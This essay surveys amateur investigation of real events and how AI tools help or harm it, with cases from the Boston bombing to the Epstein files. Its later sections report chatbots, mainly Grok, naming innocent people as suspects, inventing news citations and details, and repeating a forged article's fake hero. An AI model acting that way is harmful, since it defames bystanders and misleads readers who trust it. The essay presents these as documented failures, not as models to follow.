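# Risks and benefits of AI-assisted amateur investigation of real events

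## What amateur investigation is and what AI adds

An amateur investigator tries to establish the facts of a real event without official or professional responsibility for doing so. The event may be a shooting, a disappearance, a plane crash, or dealings recorded in a leaked archive. Detectives, coroners, accident inspectors and reporters do similar work, but an employer or a court can hold them to a standard, while an amateur usually answers to nobody. Many amateurs rely on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material such as posts, photos, maps, satellite images and records. Professionals use OSINT too, as when a police analyst reads a suspect's public posts, and amateurs also use other methods, such as interviewing witnesses in person.

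Amateur investigators can now use AI, most importantly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, and often images, to produce text. A chatbot is an LLM that people can converse with. People disagree about the effects of this help. Some think it lets the public find what officials miss, others think it spreads false accusations, and others think which of these happens depends on the investigator's method and the channel used to share the result.

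### Volunteers, forums and unidentified remains

One of the oldest forms of online amateur investigation is identifying unnamed dead people. In 1968 a body was found in Kentucky, and locals called the victim "Tent Girl". Decades later a man named Todd Matthews became preoccupied with the case and investigated it without AI. According to CBS News, he searched library records and police reports, scraped together the money for a computer, and started reading online message boards. In 1998 he saw a post by Rosemary Westbrook, who was looking for a sister missing from Lexington, Kentucky, since 1967, and contacted her. A DNA sample from Westbrook confirmed that Tent Girl was her sister, Barbara Hackmann Taylor.

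Matthews also works with the Doe Network, a group of volunteers who match missing people to unidentified remains. According to Doe Network's *About Us*, the group began as a website in 1999 and became an informal volunteer organization in 2001. Its procedure is deliberately slow. A member proposes a match, a panel of volunteers judges how likely it is, and an area director passes the promising ones to the agency in charge of the case, which confirms or rejects them, often with DNA or dental records. Doe Network's *Located & Identified Persons* counted 144 "solves and assisted solves" as of July 1, 2026, some of them by relatives or friends who had browsed the site. In one case, a man disappeared from Greensboro, North Carolina, in April 2024, and a body was found in the same city that October. A member's proposed match reached law enforcement in January 2025, and the sheriff's office confirmed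 it in May 2026. The count of 144 covers only matches that held up, so it doesn't show how often the volunteers guess wrong. A wrong guess takes up some of an official's time, but the procedure keeps it out of public view.

Websleuths, a forum about crime and missing people, also dates from 1999. It had about 243,000 registered members in October 2025. Most of its discussion is public, and administrators can verify the credentials of members with relevant expertise. In 2014 one member, Carl Koppelman, thought that a photo of Tammy Alexander, long missing from Florida, resembled a forensic portrait of a girl murdered in New York State in 1979. Koppelman notified the sheriff's offices in both states and the national database of missing persons, and a DNA comparison with Alexander's half-sister confirmed the match in January 2015.

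Reddit, by contrast, is a general discussion site where any user can open a forum on any subject, and each forum's volunteer moderators decide how strictly to enforce its rules. Users don't have to take a theory to the police before posting it where thousands of strangers can read it.

### Five steps, and the AI tools at each

An investigation of any event has roughly the same five steps: collecting material, reading it, linking items together, naming a person or a cause, and publishing or reporting the result. In practice, investigators return to earlier steps, but the order matters because an early mistake carries into later steps.

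Collecting material used to mean typing searches and saving files by hand. A chatbot with web search now writes the queries, opens the pages and returns a summary with links. An agent, meaning an LLM that can operate a browser or other software, can also page through a records portal, fill in a request form or download a few hundred files. A careful collector keeps track of provenance, which covers where material first came from, who made it, and when and where they made it. Reposting removes this information, and summarizing can too.

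Reading means working out what a single item shows. Transcription software turns recorded speech into text. Document-search tools convert scanned pages to text and can find passages by meaning as well as by exact wording, which makes a leaked archive of a million pages usable by one person. LLMs that accept images can attempt geolocation, which means working out where a photo or video was taken from visible details such as road markings, shop signs and vegetation. Image generators can turn a blurred face into a sharp one, a process called AI enhancement, by adding detail the original does not contain.

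Linking connects items, such as a jacket in one photo to a jacket in another, or a face to a social media profile. Face-search engines convert a face into a list of numbers and return the photos whose numbers are closest. The set of people, names or places that a search covers is its candidate pool, and a candidate that fits the criteria but isn't the one sought is a false match. A face search can return a similar face even when the right person isn't in the pool.

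At the naming step, it matters whether the investigator has only a lead or also has corroboration. A lead is a suggestion worth checking that independent evidence does not yet support. Corroboration is support from evidence that comes from a different source, so ten posts that all repeat one original post corroborate nothing. A chatbot asked who the man in a picture is, or why a plane came down, can assemble a fluent case that may rest on several pages with a single origin. Misidentification is naming or picturing the wrong person as having taken part in an event.

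As a last step, an amateur can send the finding privately to the police, a coroner or a newsroom, or post it publicly. LLMs draft tips and posts equally well, image generators illustrate them, and an AI agent can submit or publish them on its own. Public posting can become doxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, usually so that others can confront them.

### The Boston Marathon case

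One of the best-documented failures of amateur investigation predates nearly all of these tools. It followed the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, when two bombs exploded near the finish line at 2:49 p.m., killing three people and injuring 264.

After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the FBI collected almost 13,000 videos and more than 120,000 photographs, according to CBS News' *Manhunt* (2014), and 120 analysts at its Virginia laboratory searched the video. People had to watch it because no software could process that much video alone, as Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) reported that week. One agent watched the same segment 400 times. On Reddit, a forum called findbostonbombers opened the day after the attack and had more than 3,000 members by the following day. Its users compiled thousands of bystanders' photos. Daily Herald's *How and why they ID'd Boston bombing suspects* quotes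 the moderator as preferring "thousands of people over a select few very smart investigators any day".

Both the crowd and the FBI looked for someone who stood out, but they relied on different signs. The moderator told users to find people with black bags and to post any who looked suspicious, though many people carry bags at a marathon. The FBI's breakthrough came early on Wednesday, April 17, from a video the forum did not have. In it, a man in a white cap sets down a backpack, and when everyone around him turns toward the first explosion, he does not. He walks back the way he came, and about 20 seconds later the backpack explodes. Hardly anyone ignores a bomb, so his reaction was far more distinctive than a black bag, which hundreds of people carried. The FBI also had corroboration, which the forum lacked, for a second man, in a black cap, who appeared with the first in other images.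 Jeffrey Bauman, who lost both legs in the blast, described from a hospital bed a man in a black cap who had put a bag down and stepped away.

Forum users repeatedly suspected the wrong people. Amateurs cast suspicion on at least four innocent people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boston bombings* (2013). Two of them, both young runners, appeared on Thursday's front page of the *New York Post* under the headline "Bag Men".

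At 5:10 p.m. that Thursday, the FBI released pictures of the two men in caps and asked the public who they were. Amateurs who had been looking for suspicious figures now tried to identify these two men. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University in nearby Rhode Island, had been missing since March 16. His family had spent a month circulating his picture, which is probably why he came to mind. At 7:39 p.m., a former high school classmate tweeted that he resembled the man in the white cap. A Reddit user asked, "Is missing student Sunil Tripathi Marathon Bomber #2?" (New Statesman, 2013). Accounts differ on whether the suggestion appeared first on Twitter or Reddit. Some users compared his photograph with the FBI's, using an animation tool to bring out the similarities. The forum had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, but its moderators left the post up.

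On the same evening, according to Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013), users of the same forum found what seemed to be a clearer photo of one of the real suspects. The crowd could find good material, but it had no procedure for telling good finds from bad ones, and both went out to the same readers. Police also ran facial-recognition software, the closest thing to AI in the case, but it identified neither suspect, although official databases held pictures of both.

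Tripathi's name had been only a weak lead until early on Friday, when it became an accusation. Police were chasing the suspects through the suburb of Watertown, and thousands of people were listening to police radio online and typing out what they heard. At about 2:43 a.m. a Twitter user wrongly announced that Boston police had identified the suspects by name and that one of them was Tripathi. CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) traced the other suspect's name, Mike, to an officer spelling out an unrelated person's surname, beginning "M as in Mike". Nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi. But to anyone who had seen the Reddit thread, the supposed police announcement would have looked like independent confirmation of it.

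The effect on the rumor was abrupt. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) analyzed 10.6 million tweets from the week of the bombing. For most of the evening, tweets linking Tripathi to the attack had run at one to three a minute. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the number per ten minutes jumped from 40 to 4,690. Professionals did a good deal of the spreading. Staff at CBS, Politico and BuzzFeed retweeted the claim, according to *Social Media and Police Leadership* (Davis, Alves and Sklansky, 2014), whose first author was Boston's police commissioner at the time of the bombing. The hacker collective Anonymous sent the name to more than a million followers.

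Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 false tweets about Tripathi and 4,485 corrections, a ratio of roughly five to one. These totals are approximate because their collection had gaps. The ratio was the lowest of the three rumors they studied. A false story about a girl who died running the race drew 44 false tweets for every correction, and a theory that government agents had planted the bombs drew 18. Corrections of the Tripathi story overtook the false tweets shortly before 6:45 a.m., around when the authorities named the real suspects, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The rumor died within a few hours. The other two rumors lingered, with no such announcement to end them.

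The harm to the Tripathi family began on Thursday evening, well before the scanner tweet. They had set up a Facebook page hoping that Sunil might log on somewhere, read their notes and call home. Hateful messages filled the page, and the family took it down shortly after 10 p.m. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) reported that Sunil's sister Sangeeta counted at least 58 calls from the media between 3 and 4:11 a.m. Their mother wanted to answer every call in case it was Sunil. News trucks also came to the house. Sunil had died by suicide on March 16, the day he went missing, a month before the bombing. His body was found in Providence on April 23, the day after Reddit's general manager publicly apologized for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". Online sleuths falsely targeted another student after a shooting at Brown in December 2025, according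 to Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025).

The amateur search also influenced the FBI's decision to publish its photos, though the record doesn't show that it was decisive. Some investigators feared that the unidentified suspects would see the pictures and run, while others wanted names before a third bomb went off. Officials said afterward that they had also meant to limit the harm to people whom news media and internet users were wrongly targeting, and to prevent a chaotic race between police, reporters and online detectives. It is hard to tell how much of that pressure came from amateurs, because the press had also made errors, including the *Post*'s front page and a false cable news report that police had made an arrest.

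Tripathi can't have been one of the people the release was meant to protect, since his name surfaced only after it. Instead, the release harmed him by giving the crowd a blurry face to match. In the statement transcribed in PBS NewsHour's *FBI Releases Photos of Suspects at Briefing*, the FBI's agent in charge told the public that these images "should be the only ones" it viewed, but that instruction didn't address whose photographs people would compare with them. The police commissioner defended the release but conceded that it may have forced the brothers to act that night, when they killed Sean Collier, a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Accounts differ on how the FBI learned the brothers' names. One credits a call from their aunt and another the fingerprints of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who died after the Watertown shootout, but neither credits the forums.

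Today's AI tools could have made the night go better or worse. Transcription software might have shown that Tripathi's name never went out over the radio, or it might have garbled a surname as the listeners did. A face search might have ranked Dzhokhar Tsarnaev's profile photos first, or it might have returned a page of strangers with their names. A chatbot with web search, asked at 3 a.m. whether police had identified Tripathi, would have found thousands of tweets claiming they had and almost nothing to contradict them. At which of the five steps does AI reduce error, and at which does it add error?

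## The view that AI helps the public find what officials miss

People who are hopeful about AI-assisted amateurs are mostly thinking of the first two steps, collecting material and reading it. Their argument starts from the fact that strangers often have the missing information. The man whose tip led police to the Brown University shooter in December 2025 had happened to run into the suspect beforehand, and the volunteers who traced the missile launcher that shot down Flight MH17 in 2014 relied on pictures that local people happened to take. Neither case depended on AI. Suppose one person in 100,000 would recognize a certain nickname in an old email. If 50 detectives read the email, the chance that at least one recognizes the name is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^50, or about 0.05%. If a million members of the public read it, the chance is above 99.99%.

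A member of the public might recognize a nickname that officials miss, but only by reading the right email. At a minute a page, an archive of three million pages would take one person 50,000 hours to read, or about 25 years of full-time work. Officials with other cases won't do that, and they may not want to if the records embarrass their own government. AI can transcribe, sort and label the pages far faster, which gives the person who would recognize the nickname some chance of finding it. On this argument, AI doesn't need to be a good detective, because someone who is shown the wrong page loses only a minute. The argument is weaker for pages that AI overlooks, since nobody finds out about those.

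### The Sedition Hunters

The best evidence that a crowd can do useful work at scale predates the wide use of chatbots. On January 6, 2021, more than 2,000 supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, trying to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's election. The FBI published pictures of suspects and asked the public to identify them, much as it had in Boston. Within a week a Twitter community had formed around the hashtag #SeditionHunters. *Sedition Hunters* (Yu, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) covers a year of the community's posts and describes the tools its members built. One website placed more than 8,000 videos on a map in chronological order. Another let users filter suspects by headgear, clothing brand or the color of a face covering. A third offered face recognition, the main use of AI in the investigation.

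The builder of the face tool chose not to connect it to names, thinking this could cause serious misidentification. The tool could suggest that a masked man in one video was the bare-faced man in another, but a person still had to work out who he was. It searched only faces filmed during the attack, which also limited the damage a false match could do. A search that began with a face from the footage could confuse one person at the Capitol with another, but it couldn't implicate someone who wasn't there, as the Boston crowd did when it settled on a missing student. A user who uploaded a neighbor's portrait could still be fooled by a resemblance to someone in the footage.

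Volunteers did the rest of the work. They gave each unidentified suspect a nickname, such as #lordlonghair, or used the FBI's number for him, and logged sightings in shared spreadsheets. They also used location to find suspects. Rioters fought police for three hours at a tunnel entrance on the west side of the building, and because police had blocked the tunnel, anyone filmed entering or leaving it had probably been near the fighting. That didn't prove the person had assaulted anyone, but it was a much better reason to investigate them than carrying a black bag at a marathon. Volunteers made a poster for each suspect, asking anyone who recognized the person to contact the FBI. Many of the posters included the line "Please DO NOT post names on social media".

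The FBI told the community little beyond publishing new suspects and asking for more information, and it investigated the tips itself. News coverage in early 2022 credited amateurs with helping to identify hundreds of suspects. Yu and colleagues wrote of "numerous" arrests but gave no count, at a time when arrests from all sources totaled over 840. A precise figure would be hard to produce because the FBI could learn of the same suspect from several tips and its own work. President Trump's January 2025 clemency for the people charged over the attack has no bearing on whether the volunteers had named the right people.

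Yu and colleagues collected every English-language tweet with the hashtag from January 12, 2021 to January 12, 2022. Of the 321,662 tweets, posted by 65,282 users, only 25,324 were not retweets. The researchers ran these through topic-modeling software, which turns each tweet into numbers that reflect its meaning, groups tweets with similar numbers, and lists each group's typical words. They read at least 100 tweets from each topic they discussed. The biggest topics were requests to share a suspect's picture and contact the FBI, though almost half of the tweets fitted no topic.

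Yu and colleagues also mapped who retweeted whom. About 63% of the accounts were linked to only one other account, and 1.6% were linked to more than ten. Nearly half of all the accounts had retweeted the main one, @SeditionHunters, which never retweeted anybody. So the crowd consisted mostly of people passing on material that a few accounts had already filtered. This probably explains some of the crowd's restraint, and it means the restraint depended on those few accounts. Yu and colleagues found nothing that enforced the rule against naming people, and they warned that mistakes with terrible consequences could easily happen again. They thought a community centered on so few accounts would be an easy target for disinformation. They didn't check how many of the names sent to the FBI were wrong, so the arrests, like the Doe Network's count of solved cases, show only the successes.

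### Making the Epstein files readable

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender with many powerful friends. He died in jail in August 2019 while awaiting trial on federal sex-trafficking charges. A law signed in November 2025 required the US Department of Justice to publish its records on him, and the department released the largest batch on January 30, 2026. It contained over three million pages, about 180,000 images and 2,000 videos.

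The official search tool for the Epstein files was poor. The US Department of Justice's *Search Full Epstein Library* (2025) warns users that some material, such as handwriting, may be unsearchable or give unreliable results. Editors at five news organizations told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, that the search was hard to use, and the BBC's Ravin Sampat said it didn't allow Boolean queries, which combine terms with words like "and" and "not". The New York Times assigned dozens of journalists with AI tools to the files. By late February it had examined only a small percentage of the material, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Citizen journalists, citizen sleuths helping to unravel the tangle of Epstein documents* (2026).

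404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes an early volunteer effort by a Reddit user, nicko170, to make 33,295 pages searchable. A congressional committee had released the pages mostly as unsorted images. An LLM transcribed the print and handwriting, listed the people, organizations, places and dates on each page, regrouped loose pages into whole documents and wrote summaries. Some of the transcripts were gibberish. The database showed the transcript and a filename but not the image, so anyone who wanted to check a passage had to find the scan.

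Most of the later tools follow similar steps. Software extracts the text and builds an index, which users can often search by meaning, so that a search for "payment" also finds "wire". Some tools add a chatbot, which usually retrieves the passages that best match a question and has an LLM write an answer from them. If the software garbles a name when extracting the text, a search for that name misses the page, and the chatbot gives a fluent answer that omits what the page says.

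Jmail is the best known of these tools. Luke Igel, who runs an AI video company, and Riley Walz, a programmer known for internet stunts, built the first version in one night in November 2025, using an AI coding tool to write much of the software. Jmail displays Epstein's emails as if the reader had logged in to his Gmail account. The team later added his photos, court files and flight logs, as well as a chatbot named "Jemini". According to Arena's *You've Got Mail!*, a commercial AI service extracted the text from the PDFs. When asked how many flights Epstein had taken with Ghislaine Maxwell, his convicted accomplice, Jemini answered 13 and offered to display them. Displaying the flights is more useful than giving the number alone, because a reader can check them against the logs.

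Igel told CJR (*You've Got Jmail*, 2026) that the site had drawn over 25 million unique visitors and 450 million page views since the January release. He had put in about $10,000, and donations covered the rest. He said so small a team couldn't have built the site without AI coding models. These are the founder's own figures, and they average 18 pages per visitor, which looks more like browsing than investigating. Still, with an audience that large, someone is likely to recognize a detail that only one visitor in a million would.

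Other projects do more analysis. The volunteer site epstein-data offers full-text search of 1.43 million documents, an "Ask AI" assistant, and image and face search. beSpacific's *Welcome to the Epstein Document Network Explorer* introduces a tool in which LLMs extracted relationships between people from the emails. Its makers warn that some relationships are probably wrong, and they link each one to its source document. The Economist took files that volunteer engineers had converted and used an LLM to score 1.4 million emails by their relevance to Epstein's crimes. The model put about 1,500 threads in the most severe category, few enough for a handful of journalists to read in a few weeks. Reading those threads exposes any that the model overrated, but it may also have underrated others that nobody will read.

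### What came of the searching

The clearest case of an amateur's find leading to official action involves Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, formerly Prince Andrew. A BBC listener searched the files for initials, shortened names and place references. She found an email that appeared to show him passing confidential documents to Epstein while he was a British trade envoy, and sent the BBC a tip. The BBC reported the story, and on February 19, 2026 police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on suspicion of misconduct in public office. He has always denied wrongdoing in connection with Epstein.

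The listener did what the optimists hope for by guessing how people abbreviate things in private emails. The Reuters Institute's account doesn't mention any use of AI. Her tip may not have been decisive, since an anti-monarchy group had filed a formal complaint about similar emails, as the German broadcaster DW (2026) reported on the day of the arrest. In October the police accepted that a court had wrongly granted the warrants for searching his homes, according to The News International's *Full text of police statement on Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor search warrants* (2026). A judge ruled the warrants unlawful but said the investigation could go ahead, according to Law360's *Probe Into Andrew Continues After Search Warrants Quashed*.

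Reporting on the files also led to resignations or job losses at Goldman Sachs, Hyatt and the law firm Paul Weiss, and in the governments of Slovakia and Norway. KSL NewsRadio attributed these to news stories in general, so they can't be credited to amateurs, let alone amateurs using AI. Ellie Leonard, a New Jersey mother of four who ran a transcription business until AI made it largely obsolete, writes about the files for paying and non-paying readers. She described finding one document at 1 a.m. after an evening of scrolling.

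A less famous find relied on copies that volunteers had kept. DW's *Epstein files* (2026) describes how its journalists downloaded more than 800,000 files from the official library by mid-February and compared them with an earlier set that a public preservation project had archived. They computed a hash for each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. More than 500,000 files had disappeared from the official site in about two weeks, and others had the same name but different contents. Hashing isn't AI, and journalists rather than volunteers made the comparison, but they needed the volunteers' copy because the only other source was the department.

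AI contributed most visibly to the Epstein Photo Network, a face database from the small nonprofit outlet Decoherence Media. The outlet's cofounder Tristan Lee told the newsletter Indicator how the team identified over 400 people. Lee ran about 25,000 images through Amazon's face-recognition service for around $200 and used two commercial face-search engines to find names for some of the faces. He set the software to miss people more often than it misnamed them, and flagged low-confidence matches for checking. He had hoped to avoid looking through every image himself, but the software was too inconsistent. It would detect a man in one photo and miss him in another taken seconds later. The project took two months, and Lee's own time was by far the largest input.

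Looking at 25,000 images for 30 seconds each takes over 200 hours. AI made a project of this size feasible in this case, but people still had work to do, most of it checking.

### The innocent, the exposed and the faked

The most serious objection to this work is that an investigation's archive names many people who did nothing wrong, and a search tool returns them all in the same format. The security expert Bruce Schneier appears in the files because somebody else mentioned him in an email about internet security, as he explained in *I Am in the Epstein Files* (Schneier, 2026). Schneier could explain this to his large readership, but most people can't. Tools that map a "network" or list everyone named beside Epstein are especially likely to mislead, since two people named on the same page may have no other connection.

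Photo line-ups are the worst case, because police normally fill them with people who have nothing to do with the crime. University of Wollongong's *Epstein files reveal the power*, by the cybersecurity and psychology researcher Oliver Guidetti, reports that online mobs and politicians falsely accused IT professionals and other ordinary people whose photos came from old FBI line-ups in the archive. Guidetti doesn't name the politicians. In February 2026, according to NOTUS, Representatives Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie viewed a less redacted version of the files and told reporters that at least six people in it warranted further investigation. That night the Justice Department unredacted 16 names on a list that had shown only Epstein and Maxwell. The next day Khanna named several people on the House floor. He gave no evidence against them and said that appearing in the files didn't amount to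 criminal wrongdoing. This is very likely the episode Guidetti had in mind. Neither account indicates that AI played a part. The two representatives had privileged access and a direct line to the department, but they made the same inference that a reader of Jmail might make.

Other errors came from misreading genuine documents. A spreadsheet summarizing calls to an FBI tip line went viral as Epstein's "client list", and people kept calling it that after journalists had explained what it was. Some sleuths claimed that the length of a redaction bar matched the number of letters in a politician's name. Many names have the same length, so this method produces a false match for nearly any bar.

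Tool builders usually respond to these problems by linking every claim to the original record. EpsteinWiki, a volunteer site that launched a full set of search tools on December 4, 2026, does so throughout, according to *The Epstein Files Are Open. Somebody Tell the Billionaires to Sit Down* (Resistance Kitty, Nightfire and colleagues, 2026), a post Leonard coauthored. The site also has a desk that checks viral claims against the documents. Links are a good defense against an LLM that invents or misquotes a passage. They do little for the men in the line-up, whose pictures really are in the files, or against an anonymous caller's accusation, which really is in the tip-line spreadsheet. In such cases the reader also has to know what kind of document the link leads to.

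Victims face a different danger, that of being identified. The law told the department to protect their identities, but the January release exposed many of them, which a government lawyer partly blamed on "human or technical error". Six months later, DW's journalists still found dozens of files with names, faces or email addresses that could identify survivors, witnesses or informants. In one transcript, the department had blacked out a survivor's name on every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Survivors have described harassment and physical threats.

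Search tools make such mistakes worse. A reader is unlikely to come across a name left visible on one page in three million, but a search index can find it in a second. The department asks people to email it about information it should not have posted, but it can then correct only its own site, not the copies others have made. nicko170's database also circulates as a torrent, a shared download that nobody can easily delete. The volunteer archive that let DW detect half a million missing files would also have kept any that the department had withdrawn to protect someone.

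The builders have handled this with different degrees of care. Jmail's team did some redaction by hand. Decoherence removed women from its database if there was an indication that Epstein had abused them, and did not try to identify young women in the photos who had no other clear connection to him. Lee made an exception for three women with credible claims of abuse because they had also played key roles in Epstein's operation. EpsteinWiki replaces a survivor's name with "Jane Doe" if she asks, so she has to find the site first. It also tries to identify redacted contacts in Epstein's text messages "wherever the files allow". The Epstein files channel on the chat server of Bellingcat, an investigative outlet known for OSINT, forbids speculation and doxing and requires a source link for every piece of information.

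Some material in circulation was never in the files. DW fact-checkers examined a viral clip in which AI had added young girls to a 1997 photo of Donald Trump and Epstein. According to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, fake images of the New York politician Zohran Mamdani with his mother and Epstein started on a parody account and spread as if they were real. In response, the developer rhowardstone's *Reverse Image Search for the Epstein Files* lets anyone upload a picture and see the closest matches among 614,000 images from the archive. A clear match shows that the picture came from the files, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the official collection kept changing and the search could miss a heavily cropped copy. The search should work well on the Trump clip by returning the original photo without the girls.

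### CrimeOwl and the families of missing people

Relatives of missing people have strong reason to want this kind of help. Only 7% of US law enforcement agencies had a dedicated cold case unit in 2019, and the country has more than 250,000 unsolved murders, according to estimates reported by The Colorado Sun. Ash Ghaemi was 22 when his mother, Shaida, disappeared from a motel room in Wheat Ridge, Colorado, in 2007. Police came to treat the case as a homicide, and it went cold. Years later he began investigating it himself, realized that reading the documents could take years, and worked with a developer to build CrimeOwl. The software organizes police reports, recordings and text messages uploaded by an investigator into a dashboard. Families can also use a public part of the site to publicize a missing person and collect tips.

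Ghaemi says CrimeOwl can process thousands of pages in minutes. He also says it doesn't "hallucinate", meaning state false things as fact, because it uses only the uploaded files and not what people write on Reddit. The first claim is plausible, but his reason doesn't support the second. Restricting an LLM to a case file should keep out internet theories about the case, but the LLM can still misread a page, merge two people with the same surname or infer a link that isn't there. The New York Times also ran AI over a fixed set of documents, the Epstein files. Its team told interviewers that the results were prone to error, particularly around redactions, and its reporters treat them as tips.

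The documented results are modest. Several private investigators have used CrimeOwl, including Jason Jensen, who runs a cold case group. Jensen gave it files on the 1996 killing of six-year-old JonBenét Ramsey in Boulder and asked for likely suspects, leaving DNA aside. It returned four names in order of likelihood, with reasons, and Jensen said this saved him five hours of thinking and writing. The names are at best leads, since the ranking can't be verified while the case is unsolved, and the question excluded DNA, which might settle it. Jensen has also used the software on a missing-person case in Fremont County, Colorado, but it had produced no new leads when The Colorado Sun published its report.

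Police in Wheat Ridge use AI to draft reports and to compare faces in surveillance footage, but they are not using CrimeOwl on Shaida Ghaemi's case. Her son has a private investigator ready to start, but he can't use the software either, because the department has refused or ignored his requests for her case files.

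## The view that AI will spread more false accusations

People who worry about AI-assisted amateurs usually have in mind the first hours after an attack, rather than the months a reader can spend on existing records such as the Epstein files or Shaida Ghaemi's case file. In those hours, the police have said little, reporters are still making calls, and many people want to know who did it, so rumors spread, as they did in Boston. Someone who sees a rumor directly can at least tell that it comes from an anonymous account with no evidence. Pessimists claim that a chatbot removes this warning sign by turning the rumor into a confident answer with reputable-sounding sources.

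A chatbot that is right about nearly everything could still spread false accusations if it misidentifies who was responsible for an event before any trustworthy source has answered that question. The first chatbots could say little about who was responsible for recent events because they had no information from after their training, but a chatbot with live web search always finds something to base an answer on.

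### From rumor to confirmation in the Kirk case

On Wednesday, September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Officials did not name a suspect until Friday morning, when Utah's governor announced that the man in custody was Tyler Robinson. In the meantime, social media users accused people who had nothing to do with the shooting, including Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker who lives in Toronto and was in the city at the time. They falsely described him as a registered Democrat from Utah.

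The process began with people posting Mallinson's name, which did not require AI. As the claim spread, users asked Grok whether it was true. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X (formerly Twitter) and replies publicly when anyone asks it a question under a post. Unlike a wrong answer in a private chat, a wrong answer from Grok can therefore mislead later readers of the rumor as well as the person who asked.

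A chatbot searching for Mallinson's name at that point would have found many posts accusing him and no police statement about him. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) recorded a Grok reply that began "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News", called Mallinson the alleged suspect, and said a photo appeared to show him at the scene. None of the three outlets had reported this. If AI made the rumor worse, it did so mainly by making an unsourced claim seem to have three sources. Grok may have invented the reports, or it may have retrieved posts that falsely cited a news source and repeated their claim as fact.

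Chatbots could decline such questions, and they used to do so more often. NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, had just found that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods at nearly double the previous year's rate. According to an AFP story in Gulfshore Business, NewsGuard attributed much of the rise to chatbots' growing tendency to answer everything, using web search results that propagandists sometimes seed with false material.

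People then share the chatbot's answer as proof. The evidence for this is better in other cases than in Mallinson's. After Kirk's death, pro-Kremlin sources falsely claimed that he had been on a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies. They could cite one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, which stated that the database had added him in 2024. A few months earlier, after a gunman killed two firefighters in Idaho, X users circulated screenshots of a Grok answer about the suspect's past. *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that the details were false and went viral. The police had the right man in that case, so Grok's errors were about his past.

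CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect in Kirk's killing before officials named Robinson. Grok later posted a correction, but by then the wrong name and face had spread widely on X. CBS News didn't say whom the ten posts named, so they may not all have concerned Mallinson. The New York Times published an interview with him a day after the rumor spread, and he told reporters he was shocked by the thousands of posts calling him the killer.

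Ten posts are few compared with thousands, and people clearly made most of the accusations. But readers may give a chatbot's reply more weight than another user's post. S. Shyam Sundar, a Penn State professor who directs a center on responsible AI, told CBS News that people tend to see AI as less biased or more reliable than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan.

This trust is misplaced when the chatbot has read only the rumor, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose a reader gives a circulating name a 5% chance of being right and then consults an independent checker that confirms 90% of right names and 5% of wrong ones. A confirmation raises the chance to (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05), or about 49%. Now suppose the checker relies on the same posts as the reader, and confirms 90% of right names but also 60% of wrong ones. Its confirmation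 raises the chance only to about 7%. The reader can't tell from the reply which kind of checker produced it, and a reply that cites three news outlets by name seems to come from the independent kind.

Some errors that week did not begin with a rumor about a suspect. Late on Thursday, a Google search for the last person to ask Kirk a question returned an AI Overview that wrongly identified the questioner as the person of interest the FBI was looking for. The overview was gone by Friday morning. Google told CBS News that its systems might have misread web content or missed some context. Many pages about the shooting probably mentioned both the questioner and the person of interest, so the software could have confused the two even if nobody had accused the questioner. CBS News also found a dozen instances of Grok saying that Kirk was alive the day after his death, and Grok altered the FBI's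 photos of the suspect. In January 2026, X users had Grok "unmask" an immigration agent who had shot a woman in Minneapolis, and NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) called the results confusing.

### The man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah gathering at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al Ahmed, who owns a tobacco store, tackled one of the gunmen and took his weapon, and was shot in the arm and hand. A video of the struggle spread within hours, and people asked who he was.

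Some of Grok's answers credited "Edward Crabtree", a 47-year-old IT professional who doesn't exist. According to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025), the name came from an article on thedailyaus.world, a website registered in Iceland on the day of the attack. The address imitated that of The Daily Aus, a real Australian news site, and the article quoted Crabtree from his "hospital bed". Grok had a source in this case, and a user who followed the link would have found an article that matched the answer. Only checking the site's provenance, such as its registration date, would have shown that the article was fake.

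The Crabtree story also shows how easy it is to mislead a chatbot soon after an attack. On the first day, a forged article may be one of a handful of pages that give any name, while a week later it would be one among thousands of genuine articles. Whoever made the site may only have wanted to fool people, and it did fool many. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman thought the story had spread widely enough to need a correction on X.

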